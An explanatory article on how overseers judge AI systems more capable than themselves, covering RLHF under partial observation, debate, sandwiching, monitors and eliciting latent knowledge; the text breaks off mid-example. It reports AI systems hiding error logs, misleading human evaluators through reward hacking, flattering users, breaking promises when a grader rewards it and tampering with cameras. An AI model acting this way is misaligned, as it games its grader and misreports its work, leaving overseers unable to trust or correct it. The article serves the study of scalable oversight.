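# Information asymmetry between human overseers and stronger AI systems

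## In what ways can an AI know more than the person who oversees it?

In economics, information asymmetry means that one side of a transaction knows something relevant that the other does not. For example, the seller of a used car knows about faults that the buyer has to guess at. In AI safety, the term describes the position of an *overseer*, the person or weaker model that evaluates the work of a more capable AI system. Developers rely on the overseer's judgments during training to determine which behaviour the AI learns, and once the AI is in use, to accept or reject what it proposes. Both jobs get harder as the gap in capability grows, because the overseer becomes less able to tell a good answer from one that only looks good.

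The usual way of training on such verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its simplest form a person sees two attempts at a task and picks the better one. Developers fit a scoring model to a large number of these choices, then adjust the AI so that its work scores highly. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, set out the standard mathematical account. If the two attempts have true values $G_1$ and $G_2$, the person picks the first with probability

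$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (G_1 - G_2)}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably the person responds to differences in value. With $\beta = 1$ and a difference of 2, the better attempt wins about 88% of the time; with no difference the choice is a coin flip. Occasional mistakes do little harm under this model, since enough comparisons still fix the value of every attempt up to an added constant, and training needs nothing more to find the best behaviour. But the result assumes that the person sees everything that happened. A person who sees only part of it compares what they believe happened, and training then favours work that looks good to them.

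### Three gaps in one decision

Suppose a company's billing program has started charging some customers twice. An AI system investigates and offers two repairs. Repair A adds a filter that catches the second charge and cancels it. Repair B rewrites the part of the program that sends payments. The AI recommends Repair A, and a manager who does not write code has to approve one.

Suppose an AI is advising a manager on how to repair a payment system. It has read the server logs, and she has not. It can trace a payment through the code, which she could not do even with the code in front of her. It can also predict the results of each repair, for example that within a year Repair A will become a tangle of exceptions that only the AI can maintain, while Repair B will cause a month of disruption and no trouble after that. Its recommendation may be sound for reasons she cannot see, but it may also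 be the kind that past managers tended to approve.

The unread logs are an example of an *information gap*, meaning that the AI has seen evidence the overseer has not. Lang and colleagues describe a case similar to the billing one, in which an assistant installs graphics software and can discard the error messages. A user who sees no errors cannot tell whether the assistant left the system alone or hid a failed installation. Being cleverer would not help the user, because the missing evidence has to be disclosed. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates this with a coin flip, since two parties cannot usefully argue over whether the coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the result.

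Disclosure also has to be believable. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran experiments in which AI systems had read an article that their judge had not. The systems could quote the article to the judge, and a separate tool confirmed that each quote appeared in it. Without such verification, even an AI that shares the overseer's goals can fail to convince her. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, models a human and an AI who play as a team. Only the human knows what she wants, and only the AI, which has inspected the situation, knows how good its proposed action is. In one range of cases, the AI knows that the action is harmful and that a shutdown would help, but the human relies on her prior expectations and does not step in. Tong attributes this avoidable harm to the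 human having no reason to believe the AI's messages.

Even if the manager has every log and the whole program, an *ability gap* remains, meaning that the AI can work out things from the shared evidence that she cannot. Kenton and colleagues regard this as the more important case in the long run. They argue that hiding a text from the judge is an artificial handicap, whereas the lasting difference between people and superhuman systems will probably extend to mathematics, logic, creativity and factual knowledge. They therefore added tasks in which the judge sees everything the AI sees but is worse at the task.

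An overseer who is less able than an AI needs help checking its work. Irving and colleagues rank tasks by how hard they are for a person to do or judge. A person can do the easiest tasks, and can judge some others on sight without being able to do them, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. In harder cases, an answer has a flaw too subtle for the person to notice unless something points it out, and the criticism may itself be flawed. Irving and colleagues use the board game Go as an example of useful help. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human player, is good, but can watch two copies of the program play the game to the end and count the score.

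There is a *planning gap* when the AI can foresee and arrange later consequences that the overseer cannot trace, such as the tangle that Repair A will become in a year. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with another Go program, AlphaGo, which played the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Move 37 of their second game baffled top players, who took it for a blunder and saw its brilliance only after the game. Rewarding a baffling move is safe in Go because the rules settle who won. When the reward only approximates what people want, a baffling strategy that scores well might be a discovery or might have exploited the scoring, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that people can always tell which.

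Waiting a year and rewarding whichever repair turned out well would teach the AI any sequence of steps that ends in a good-looking result, including early steps that spoil the later evaluation. Farquhar and colleagues propose that the overseer instead judge each step in advance, by how useful she expects it to be, and that training ignore what happens afterwards. The manager would rate Repair A on her own forecast of who will be able to maintain it, regardless of how few complaints come in next quarter. However, an overseer following this rule would have had no grounds for rewarding Move 37.

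These gaps overlap. Giving someone ten thousand lines of logs they cannot read turns an information gap into an ability gap, and forecasting also depends partly on ability. The distinction is still useful because a remedy for one gap can leave another unchanged. For example, genuine log extracts can give the manager missing information about what has happened, but they don't show what will happen next year.

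### Debate and consultancy

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to keep supervision accurate when the AI is more capable than its overseer. Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed, is one of the best known. One AI argues for Repair A and an equally capable one argues for Repair B. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the manager, now called the *judge*, decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In training, each debater learns to maximise its chance of winning.

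That makes debate a *zero-sum game*, in which whatever one player gains the other loses, as in chess or rock-paper-scissors. Debate also borrows the idea of an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each option at random a third of the time, because neither can do better against an opponent who does that. The hope is that honesty is an equilibrium in debate. If the advocate of Repair A lies about the logs and its opponent can easily expose the lie, the advocate loses and would do better to change its strategy. Irving and colleagues base this hope on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they treat whether that is true in any given setting as an empirical question.

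In *consultancy*, the usual comparison condition for debate, one AI argues for one answer with no opponent, and the judge may question it before deciding. Experimenters commonly assign the answer, so that the consultant argues for the wrong one half the time. Kenton and colleagues intend this as a worst-case imitation of human feedback, in which the overseer cannot tell right answers from wrong ones and the AI is persuasive either way. In an "open" version, the consultant picks its own side. In a further baseline, the judge answers without help, which shows whether either method improves accuracy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not improve it.

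### Sandwiching

These methods are hard to test, because if the overseer cannot tell whether the AI is right, neither she nor the experimenter can easily tell whether the method worked. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) suggested addressing this with *sandwiching*, in which researchers choose a task that a model does better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group tries to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only check the results at the end. Cotra's examples include people who cannot program supervising a model that writes code, and people who speak only one of two languages supervising a model that translates between them.

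Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions from one of two tests, with and without a chat assistant that often made mistakes. One test, MMLU, consists largely of specialised exam questions. The other, QuALITY, has questions about stories of some 5,000 words, which participants could not read in the five minutes they had per question. An answer key took the place of the experts.

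| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants working with the model did better on two tests, QuALITY and MMLU, than either they or the model did alone, although they only talked to it. The tests resemble two different information gaps. On QuALITY, the model had the whole story and the participants in effect did not, so they got it to disclose passages by asking for quotations, which they then looked up. On MMLU there was no text to consult, so participants asked for definitions before asking for an answer, put each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question, and cleared the conversation in between to check whether it stayed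 consistent.

Bowman and colleagues counted only four participants per test, after dropping a fifth participant from each group who scored too high unaided (84% and 89%) to pass as a non-expert. They also told participants the right answer after every question, information that real overseers don't have. The help raised confidence as well as accuracy. On the exam questions where the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Sandwiching also requires experts, or an answer key, more reliable than the model.

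### Finding an answer and checking one

The size of an AI's lead at a task is a surprisingly poor guide to how hard its work is to check. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. They can, even when the fluid starts at rest and the outside force on it is smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, having exchanged 2.7 million messages and written some 130 billion tokens (fragments of words). A person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need roughly seven centuries to get through it all.

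Nobody has to check every step of the proof by hand, because a computer can do so once the proof is written in the programming language Lean. Writing it out in Lean and verifying it there took a further 17 hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that people still have to make sure that the statement proved in Lean is the one mathematicians meant. Overseers are therefore at only a small disadvantage in checking the proof, even though the AI's mathematical ability far exceeds theirs.

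A small risk of error remains. A reader of Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) thought a wrongly translated problem statement was a more likely source of error than a bug in Lean. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, Reservoir's page for a collection of formal versions of these problems, shows how that can happen. A review in September 2026 found the statements of the Hodge and Yang–Mills problems incomplete. The collection also contains a valid proof that at least one of the official Navier–Stokes alternatives holds, but the proof uses no fluid dynamics, so someone who asked for a proof of that statement would get a correct but worthless one.

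Most work is harder to check than a formal proof, which software such as Lean can verify. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* ranks tasks by how much effort they take to check compared with the effort to solve them. A sudoku takes a while to solve but moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it. A new diet takes seconds to propose and years to test. Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and good test cases spare the checker from reading code. An adversary makes checking harder. A commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* points out that a checker has to work on every possible input, including those an opponent has picked to fool it. Lean is designed to meet that standard, but a tired manager can be fooled by a persuasive memo.

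No tool can check policy advice or research strategy the way Lean checks a proof. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) separates "crisp" tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as correct, from "fuzzy" ones, where they may not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Others are difficult because human judgement is also systematically wrong, and the paper gives steering a body of research as an example. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a light-carrying aether without good evidence, and an expert panel of the time would have approved a research plan built on it. Experiments eventually corrected that mistake, but mistakes in advice that people act on only once, or whose effects take decades to show, may never be corrected.

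The manager can test only part of her decision now. She can find out whether Repair A stops the double charges by running a thousand test payments through the program and counting how many are charged twice, without reading any code. No test can yet show whether it is the better repair for the company over the coming year, so if the AI learns from her answer to that question, it learns from her opinion.

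## What goes wrong when people reward work they cannot fully check?

Economists call this the *principal–agent problem*. A principal relies on an agent who acts for her and knows more than she does, as a patient relies on a doctor. She decides in advance how the agent's pay will depend on what she can observe afterwards. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) distinguishes two versions of the problem. With *hidden action*, the principal cannot see what the agent does, and cannot infer it from the result because luck also plays a part. A patient who recovers slowly does not know whether the doctor was careless. With *hidden information*, the principal may see the action but not the evidence the agent based it on, so she cannot tell whether it was the right one. Arrow's example is a factory in a planned economy, whose managers may conceal how much it could produce because a low target is easier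 to meet.

The manager who has to approve a repair to the billing program cannot tell whether the logs support the AI's recommendation. If the AI reports that it tested the repair thoroughly, she also cannot tell whether it did.

The textbook remedy for work that cannot be fully checked is to pay for something observable that good work makes more likely. Arrow notes that doctors do not charge by results, although they fit the theory almost perfectly. Their patients rely instead on malpractice law, reputation and the ethics doctors learn during their education. Developers would like an AI to have something like professional ethics, but if they teach it by rewarding good conduct, they can reward only the conduct that overseers can see.

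### Scoring what the manager believes

Lang and colleagues work out what training does in that position. The person comparing two attempts responds to the value she expects each one to have, given the part she saw:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\, G(s')$$

Here $s$ is what really happened, $o$ is what she saw of it, and $B(s' \mid o)$ is the probability she gives that $s'$ happened. $G$ is the true value. Developers want the AI to achieve a high average $G$, but standard training on her choices produces the behaviour with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$.

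Suppose a repair that works is worth 1 and one that fails is worth 0, and two versions of the AI each succeed 60% of the time. The first always shows the manager its error log, which reveals whether the repair worked. It scores 1 on 60% of attempts and 0 on the rest, an average of 0.6. The second always hides the log. The manager sees no errors and believes there is a 90% chance that the repair worked, so every attempt scores 0.9. Training favours the second version, even though both succeed equally often.

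The bias is hard to spot in any single choice. Under the choice formula given earlier, with $\beta = 1$, she prefers a repair with no log to a visible success 47.5% of the time and to a visible failure 71% of the time. In about 57% of all comparisons, she picks the version that hides its log. These comparisons are enough for the scoring model to learn the value 0.9. Since that value comes from her beliefs, the second version would keep its score even if its real success rate dropped to 30%. A third version could do better by showing the log after a success and hiding it after a failure, for an average score of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96.

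Knowing that logs can be hidden may not help the manager much. If it lowers her estimate of the chance of success from 90% to 70%, the version that hides its logs still scores higher. If she knew exactly how that second version behaves, she would put its chance of success at 60%, and the first two versions would score the same. Lang and colleagues show that, in general, a person who knows the AI's behaviour precisely and reasons perfectly gives correct scores on average, though they call this case unrealistic. The open version scores higher only if she gives a missing log less than 0.6, either because she takes it as a sign of failure or because she marks down the hiding itself.

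Lang and colleagues' software installer shows how these two reasons combine. A failed installation costs the user 5 points, and hiding the failure costs a further $r$. A user who sees no message thinks, with probability $p$, that the assistant hid a failure, and otherwise that it never tried, which costs nothing. Silence therefore scores $-p(5+r)$ against $-5$ for a visible failure, and hiding pays whenever

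$$p < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

If the user does not mind concealment for its own sake ($r = 0$), hiding benefits the assistant unless the user is certain that it is happening. With $r = 5$, hiding stops benefiting the assistant once the user thinks the probability of concealment is at least 50%. In simulated training runs, the assistant's behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts.

Lang and colleagues call this kind of failure *deceptive inflation*, in which the AI raises its score while making the person overestimate its work by more than she otherwise would. The opposite failure is *overjustification*, in which the AI sacrifices real value to stop her from underestimating its work. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with a supervisor proving how much work went into the past week, leaving no time to plan the next one. Too much suspicion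 can cause overjustification. When an installation is unlikely to work, the assistant should leave the system alone, but a suspicious user interprets its silence as a cover-up. Training then teaches the assistant to attempt the installation anyway, where the user can see it.

Their main theorem applies when what happened fully determines what the person sees. If training then prefers an inferior behaviour to the best one, the preferred behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the best.

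### Evidence from trained models

The theorem does not show how often ordinary training misleads real people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early experiment on this, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer two-choice questions about the QuALITY stories and argue for its answer, and another to solve programming problems from the APPS collection. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after training.

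For the stories, Wen and colleagues tried two scoring models, one fitted to human judgments of this task and the other to general preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site. No comparable data existed for the programs. In a pilot, evaluators had typically written two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs in training for passing the two easiest tests in the collection.

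| | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific scoring | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general scoring | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. After training, the story model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Wrong programs became harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. This is *reward hacking*, scoring well on the training reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. It is also called *judge hacking* when the model exploits a judge's predictable errors. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models became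 more accurate and misled people far less.

Researchers disagree about how much of this would happen in a well-run training pipeline. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and re-ran part of the experiment. They found that the training code cut each story off so early that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained, so the model could not learn to answer them correctly. The scoring model did not see the story, so it could only reward answers that sounded right.

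When Chandna and colleagues restored the full stories, used a newer model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. When they put the cuts back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the score rose. So the missing text explains why the model failed to learn the task, but cannot alone explain why the original model got slightly worse at it. They re-ran only the version with general scoring and did not repeat the human evaluations. On the programming task, they found milder cuts in roughly a third of the problem descriptions and did not retrain the model.

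*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that cutting long texts is common in training software, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the scoring model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. This set-up fairly represents a severe information gap, and the result is what one would expect from Lang and colleagues' theory. But the original paper presented the set-up as standard practice, and its figures are a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people when the scoring model can see the relevant evidence.

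Chandna and colleagues accept that training has taught commercial systems to mislead people, though they attribute this to ratings from users rather than from hired evaluators. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the model praising a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) connects such flattery to earlier findings that human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. In these cases, the raters rewarded something other than accuracy even though no evidence was hidden from anyone.

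*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests more directly whether training makes a model cater to its grader. It compares an early and a late stage of the same model's reinforcement learning. The researchers led some copies of each to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership demands honesty, and led other copies to believe the reverse. The early copies broke an explicit promise 40% of the time when they believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when they believed it rewarded honesty. The late copies broke it only 9% of the time when they believed the grader rewarded honesty, but the difference between the two beliefs was much larger than for the early copies. A second test, in which the model could falsify a log, showed the same pattern. The late model may look more honest than the early one when it expects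 the grader to reward honesty, but its honesty depends more on that expectation.

### Correcting for what the overseer misses

One remedy leaves the manager's view as it is and changes how the training system interprets her choices. If the system is given what she saw and what she would have believed, it can infer her values from her choices. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated person in four small cases where standard training had failed. The method found the best behaviour in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck.

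Some feedback still doesn't contain enough information to determine what the person values. In the installer example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages. The user's choices reveal only the average value she places on the two cases, so a scoring model could fit all her choices perfectly while assigning an enormous value to success with the messages off. Applying the method to real people would also require knowing their beliefs, which differ from person to person. For cases where the AI understands the visible evidence no better than the person does, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests the simpler fix of showing the scoring model only what the person saw, so that it cannot wrongly attribute the person's approval to hidden details.

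Another approach is to train a second AI, the monitor, to read the whole record of what the first one did and look for deception. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. A fixed verifier, itself a language model, checks the monitor's report and awards $+c$ for correctly exposing a deception, 0 for correctly reporting that there was none, and $-c$ for anything else. The monitor's objective is to maximise this score, $V$, while the first AI's is to maximise its ordinary reward minus $\lambda V$.

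Deception is no longer worthwhile once the expected penalty exceeds the gain from fooling the evaluator. In the billing example, hiding the log gains 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so with a monitor that always catches it and $c = 1$, any $\lambda$ above 0.3 is enough to deter it. Even with an imperfect verifier, the monitor does best by being accurate if the verifier's average error on every report is below $c/2$, because a correct report is always worth at least $c$ more than an incorrect one. The penalty must also remain large enough to deter deception after allowing for those errors.

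Li and colleagues tested the method on small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It reduced deception in a role-playing task by 26.0% more than the best alternative, and improved success without deception by 15.3% on a search task and 39.8% on a shopping task. The gains persisted when a less capable model monitored a stronger one. Li and colleagues argue that a monitor has to keep learning because a more capable AI can evade a fixed one. They also argue that training an AI to confess depends on the AI recognising and disclosing its own faults.

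This would help the manager with logs she has no time to read. It would help less with a repair whose flaw is too subtle for the verifier to confirm. The monitor might then receive a penalty for an accurate warning, and it would learn to stop giving such warnings.

### Getting an AI to report what it knows

If the AI knows about the flaw, the manager would like to be able to ask about it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) made this a separate research problem. In its central example (summarised in Multicore's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*), a model predicts what security cameras will show, and a planning program picks actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions work by tampering with the cameras. The model's internal workings may register the tampering, but the footage does not show it. The task is to train a *reporter*, a part of the system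 that answers questions about what the model knows.

The obvious method is to ask the reporter questions whose answers people know and reward it for answering correctly. Suppose the manager has had engineers check 1,000 past repairs and label them all correctly. One possible reporter, the *direct translator*, reports whether the model represents a repair as sound. Another, the *human simulator*, predicts what the engineers would conclude. If the model's representations are accurate, both reporters answer all 1,000 questions correctly and earn the same reward. They differ only on a new repair with a flaw that the engineers would miss, which the simulator would report as sound.

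Mistakes in the labels make this worse. If the engineers got 20 of the 1,000 wrong in a predictable way, the direct translator would score 980 and the simulator 1,000. Training would then favour the simulator, which tells people what they would have believed anyway.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove general versions of both points. They define an honest answer as the one the AI itself considers most probable. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every AI that does as well as possible on the training reward in all circumstances is a simulator of the evaluator. If the evaluator is perfect during training but would err in some other situation, training may still produce the simulator. The problem can arise even without hidden evidence. They describe a drone whose operator receives the same laser-scan data as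 the drone's AI but cannot interpret it, which is an ability gap.

The second theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a guarantee of honesty but does not give the probability that training will go wrong. It also covers only training that treats AIs the same if they perform equally well on the training cases, so it may not apply to a method that inspects the model's internal workings or favours direct translators in some other way. On the other hand, Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the AI divide the world into the same variables. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center identifies matching an AI's model of the world to a person's as the core difficulty, so the proof leaves out much of what makes the problem hard.

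The Alignment Research Center, where the 2021 report was written, offered prizes for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* lists 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, but most of the submissions explored approaches the center had already considered. The center's announcements show that it later built its approach around the more basic mathematical question of how to formalise the "presumption of independence", the habit of treating quantities as unrelated until there is reason to think otherwise.

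Researchers have made more practical progress with *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tests whether probes can find the true answer inside a model that is giving a false one. The researchers trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes could usually still recover the correct answer, especially from the models' middle layers.

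Wen and colleagues had less success with a probing method that was nearly perfect at spotting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it. On their own programming model, the method did little better than guessing. One possible explanation is that the "Bob" models had been taught to give wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly, whereas Wen's model may often not have known that its program was wrong, in which case the probe had no such knowledge to detect. For the manager, a probe that finds no sign of a flaw could mean that the repair is sound, that the AI has missed the flaw too, or that the probe has failed.

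*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes using the differences between weak and strong overseers. During training, the model is told how good its evaluator is and learns what that evaluator would reward. In use, developers tell it that the evaluator is ideal. For the billing repair, developers would train the model on verdicts from a hurried manager, a careful manager and a team of engineers, then ask for the answer that would satisfy someone who sees everything. They would hope that the model continues the trend towards the truth. But it has never had feedback from an ideal evaluator, and it could equally learn to imagine a more thorough team of engineers with the same blind spots.

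## Why might two opposed experts reveal what one would hide?

A manager who cannot trust one AI's account of a repair could consult a second AI that gains whenever the first loses. Whether this helps depends mostly on what she can check. Economists worked out much of the answer for human advisers, starting with the case of a single adviser whose claims nobody can verify.

### Advice that nobody can check

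Suppose the right amount to spend on the repair could be anything from nothing to $100,000, and the manager considers every amount equally likely. Her adviser knows the right amount but always wants her to spend $5,000 more. If she took its figures at face value, the adviser would add $5,000 to each one. If she subtracted $5,000 to compensate, it would add $10,000. The adviser therefore can't keep giving truthful exact figures, though it can give truthful rough ones.

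Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that an adviser whose preferences differ from the listener's in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in. Economists call this *cheap talk*, because statements do not directly affect anyone's payoff and the listener cannot verify them. In the textbook version, the truth is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants her choice to match the truth, while the adviser wants it to be higher by a bias $b$. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the listener's actual choice and the choice they want.

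When the truth falls exactly on the boundary between two ranges, the adviser must be indifferent between reporting one and reporting the other. That forces each range to be $4b$ wider than the one below it. If the lowest has width $w$, the widths of $N$ ranges add up to $Nw + 2N(N-1)b$. This total must equal 1 and $w$ must be positive, so the adviser can send $N$ distinguishable messages only if

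$$2N(N-1)b < 1$$

A bias of $5,000 out of $100,000 is $b = 1/20$. The left side is then 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the adviser can send at most three. These mean "below $13,300", "between $13,300 and $46,700" and "above $46,700", and the manager responds by spending the middle of each range, which is $6,700, $30,000 or $73,300. An adviser who knows that the right amount is $40,000 would like her to spend $45,000. The middle message leads her to spend an amount closer to $45,000 than the top one would, so the adviser has no reason to lie. With a bias of $25,000, or $b = 1/4$, the left side is exactly 1 for two messages, which is already too much. The manager then learns nothing and spends $50,000 whatever the adviser says.

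Adding a second adviser with the opposite stake does not help if the manager can check nothing. Suppose one AI wants Repair A chosen and another wants Repair B, whatever the logs contain. Each AI can make the same statements whether or not Repair A works, and the same statements lead to the same verdict. The AIs are therefore playing the same zero-sum game in both situations, and if both play optimally, the manager chooses Repair A equally often whether or not it works.

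### Evidence and opposed interests

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes *verifiable disclosure* as the other main approach in economics, in which advisers can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose the billing logs contain ten relevant entries, three favouring Repair A and seven favouring Repair B. An AI that wants Repair A shows the manager only the three. If she considers only what she sees, she picks Repair A. But if she knows that there are ten entries and which repair the AI wants, she can work out that the other seven favour Repair B, because the AI would have shown her any that favoured Repair A.

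*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) describes when a single biased adviser can be enough: the person deciding must reason well about the adviser's strategy, know which variables matter and know what the adviser wants. If she is naive or poorly informed, competition between advisers is not generally enough, since two AIs that both prefer Repair A might show her the same three entries. But if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed, she needs much less skill and prior knowledge. One AI shows her three entries, the other shows her seven, and she only has to compare them.

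The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the condition for full revelation: whatever the truth is, at least one adviser must want it known. That adviser must also be able to prove it. This condition suits an overseer who may not know how many log entries exist and so cannot draw conclusions from the missing ones.

Someone also has to find the evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, study a case in which searching takes effort that the manager cannot observe, and she can base pay only on the final decision. Suppose separate searches for evidence favouring Repair A and Repair B each succeed 60% of the time. If evidence turns up for only one repair, the manager chooses it. If evidence turns up for both or neither, she leaves the program unchanged.

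A single investigator paid whenever she chooses a repair would search only one side, because that leads to a repair 60% of the time. Searching both sides leads to a repair only 48% of the time, since two successful searches cancel each other out. Paying her when she leaves the program alone would be worse, because she could then earn the money without searching. In this model, no payment based on the decision alone can make one investigator search both sides if each search succeeds at least half the time. Two advocates, one for each side, will both search if the prize is large enough, because each wins 24% of the time when both search and never wins without searching.

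An adviser with a strong view may also withhold more. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an adviser who shares the decision-maker's goals but disagrees with her about what is probably true. In this model, as the disagreement grows, the adviser searches harder but reveals less of what it finds.

### The rules of debate

Irving and colleagues designed debate between two AIs for an overseer who can check small things but not the whole question. Both AIs see the question and state their answers before they argue. They may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. After training, developers can use the AI's answers without holding a debate each time.

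Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They don't compare the beaches or the weather, because each debater picks the objection most likely to defeat its opponent's answer. A short exchange between strong debaters can therefore stand in for all the arguments they might have had. For this to work, a debater must stick to its answer. If the first one switches to Hawaii, it has admitted that Alaska was not the best choice and should lose. The judge must also accept that one serious flaw can defeat an answer, even if the opponent ignores several other points in the answer's favour.

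Lying is plausibly harder than refuting a lie, because a liar's story has to fit everything the judge might check, while an opponent needs to find only one place where it doesn't fit. Irving and colleagues tried this informally with people debating whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal a single pixel to the judge. In their example, an honest debater says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye, and the liar says it is a blade of grass. The honest debater answers that grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle. The argument goes on like this until they disagree about one pixel, which the honest debater reveals.

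The debaters could describe many more pixels than they could reveal. If one misstated a pixel's colour, the other could expose the error and win, so a debater who let a claim pass was in effect accepting it. This threat of exposure made claims believable even when the judge did not verify them. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game when the players knew how to play, but they reported no formal results from it.

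### How a limited judge can settle a large question

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to show how far this could go in principle. A program runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. *PSPACE* is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows within the same kind of limit, however long it takes. One example is who wins a turn-limited game of Go with perfect play, on boards of any size. Complexity theorists widely believe that some PSPACE questions are beyond any polynomial-time program.

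Replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program $H$. With no help, it can answer only the questions such programs can answer. If an AI may submit one statement, the judge can also settle questions with an easily checked solution, such as whether a large sudoku can be completed. If a second AI may reply, the first wins when it has a claim that survives every possible rebuttal. Further statements extend the pattern:

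$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

Here $q$ is the question, $\exists$ means "there is" and $\forall$ means "for every". In words, the first debater has an opening statement such that, whatever the second replies, the first has an answer, and so on until the judge accepts. If both debaters play optimally and the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide every question in PSPACE.

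An example shows why this saves so much work. Suppose a company has 1,024 charges that total $51,200. One debater, the claimant, says they total $51,300, and the other, the challenger, disputes this. The claimant must then give one total for the first 512 charges and another for the last 512. The true totals are $25,000 and $26,200, but the claimant's two figures must add up to $51,300, so at least one must be wrong. The claimant gives $25,100 and $26,200, and the challenger disputes the first. The claimant then splits those 512 charges into two groups of 256 and gives a total for each.

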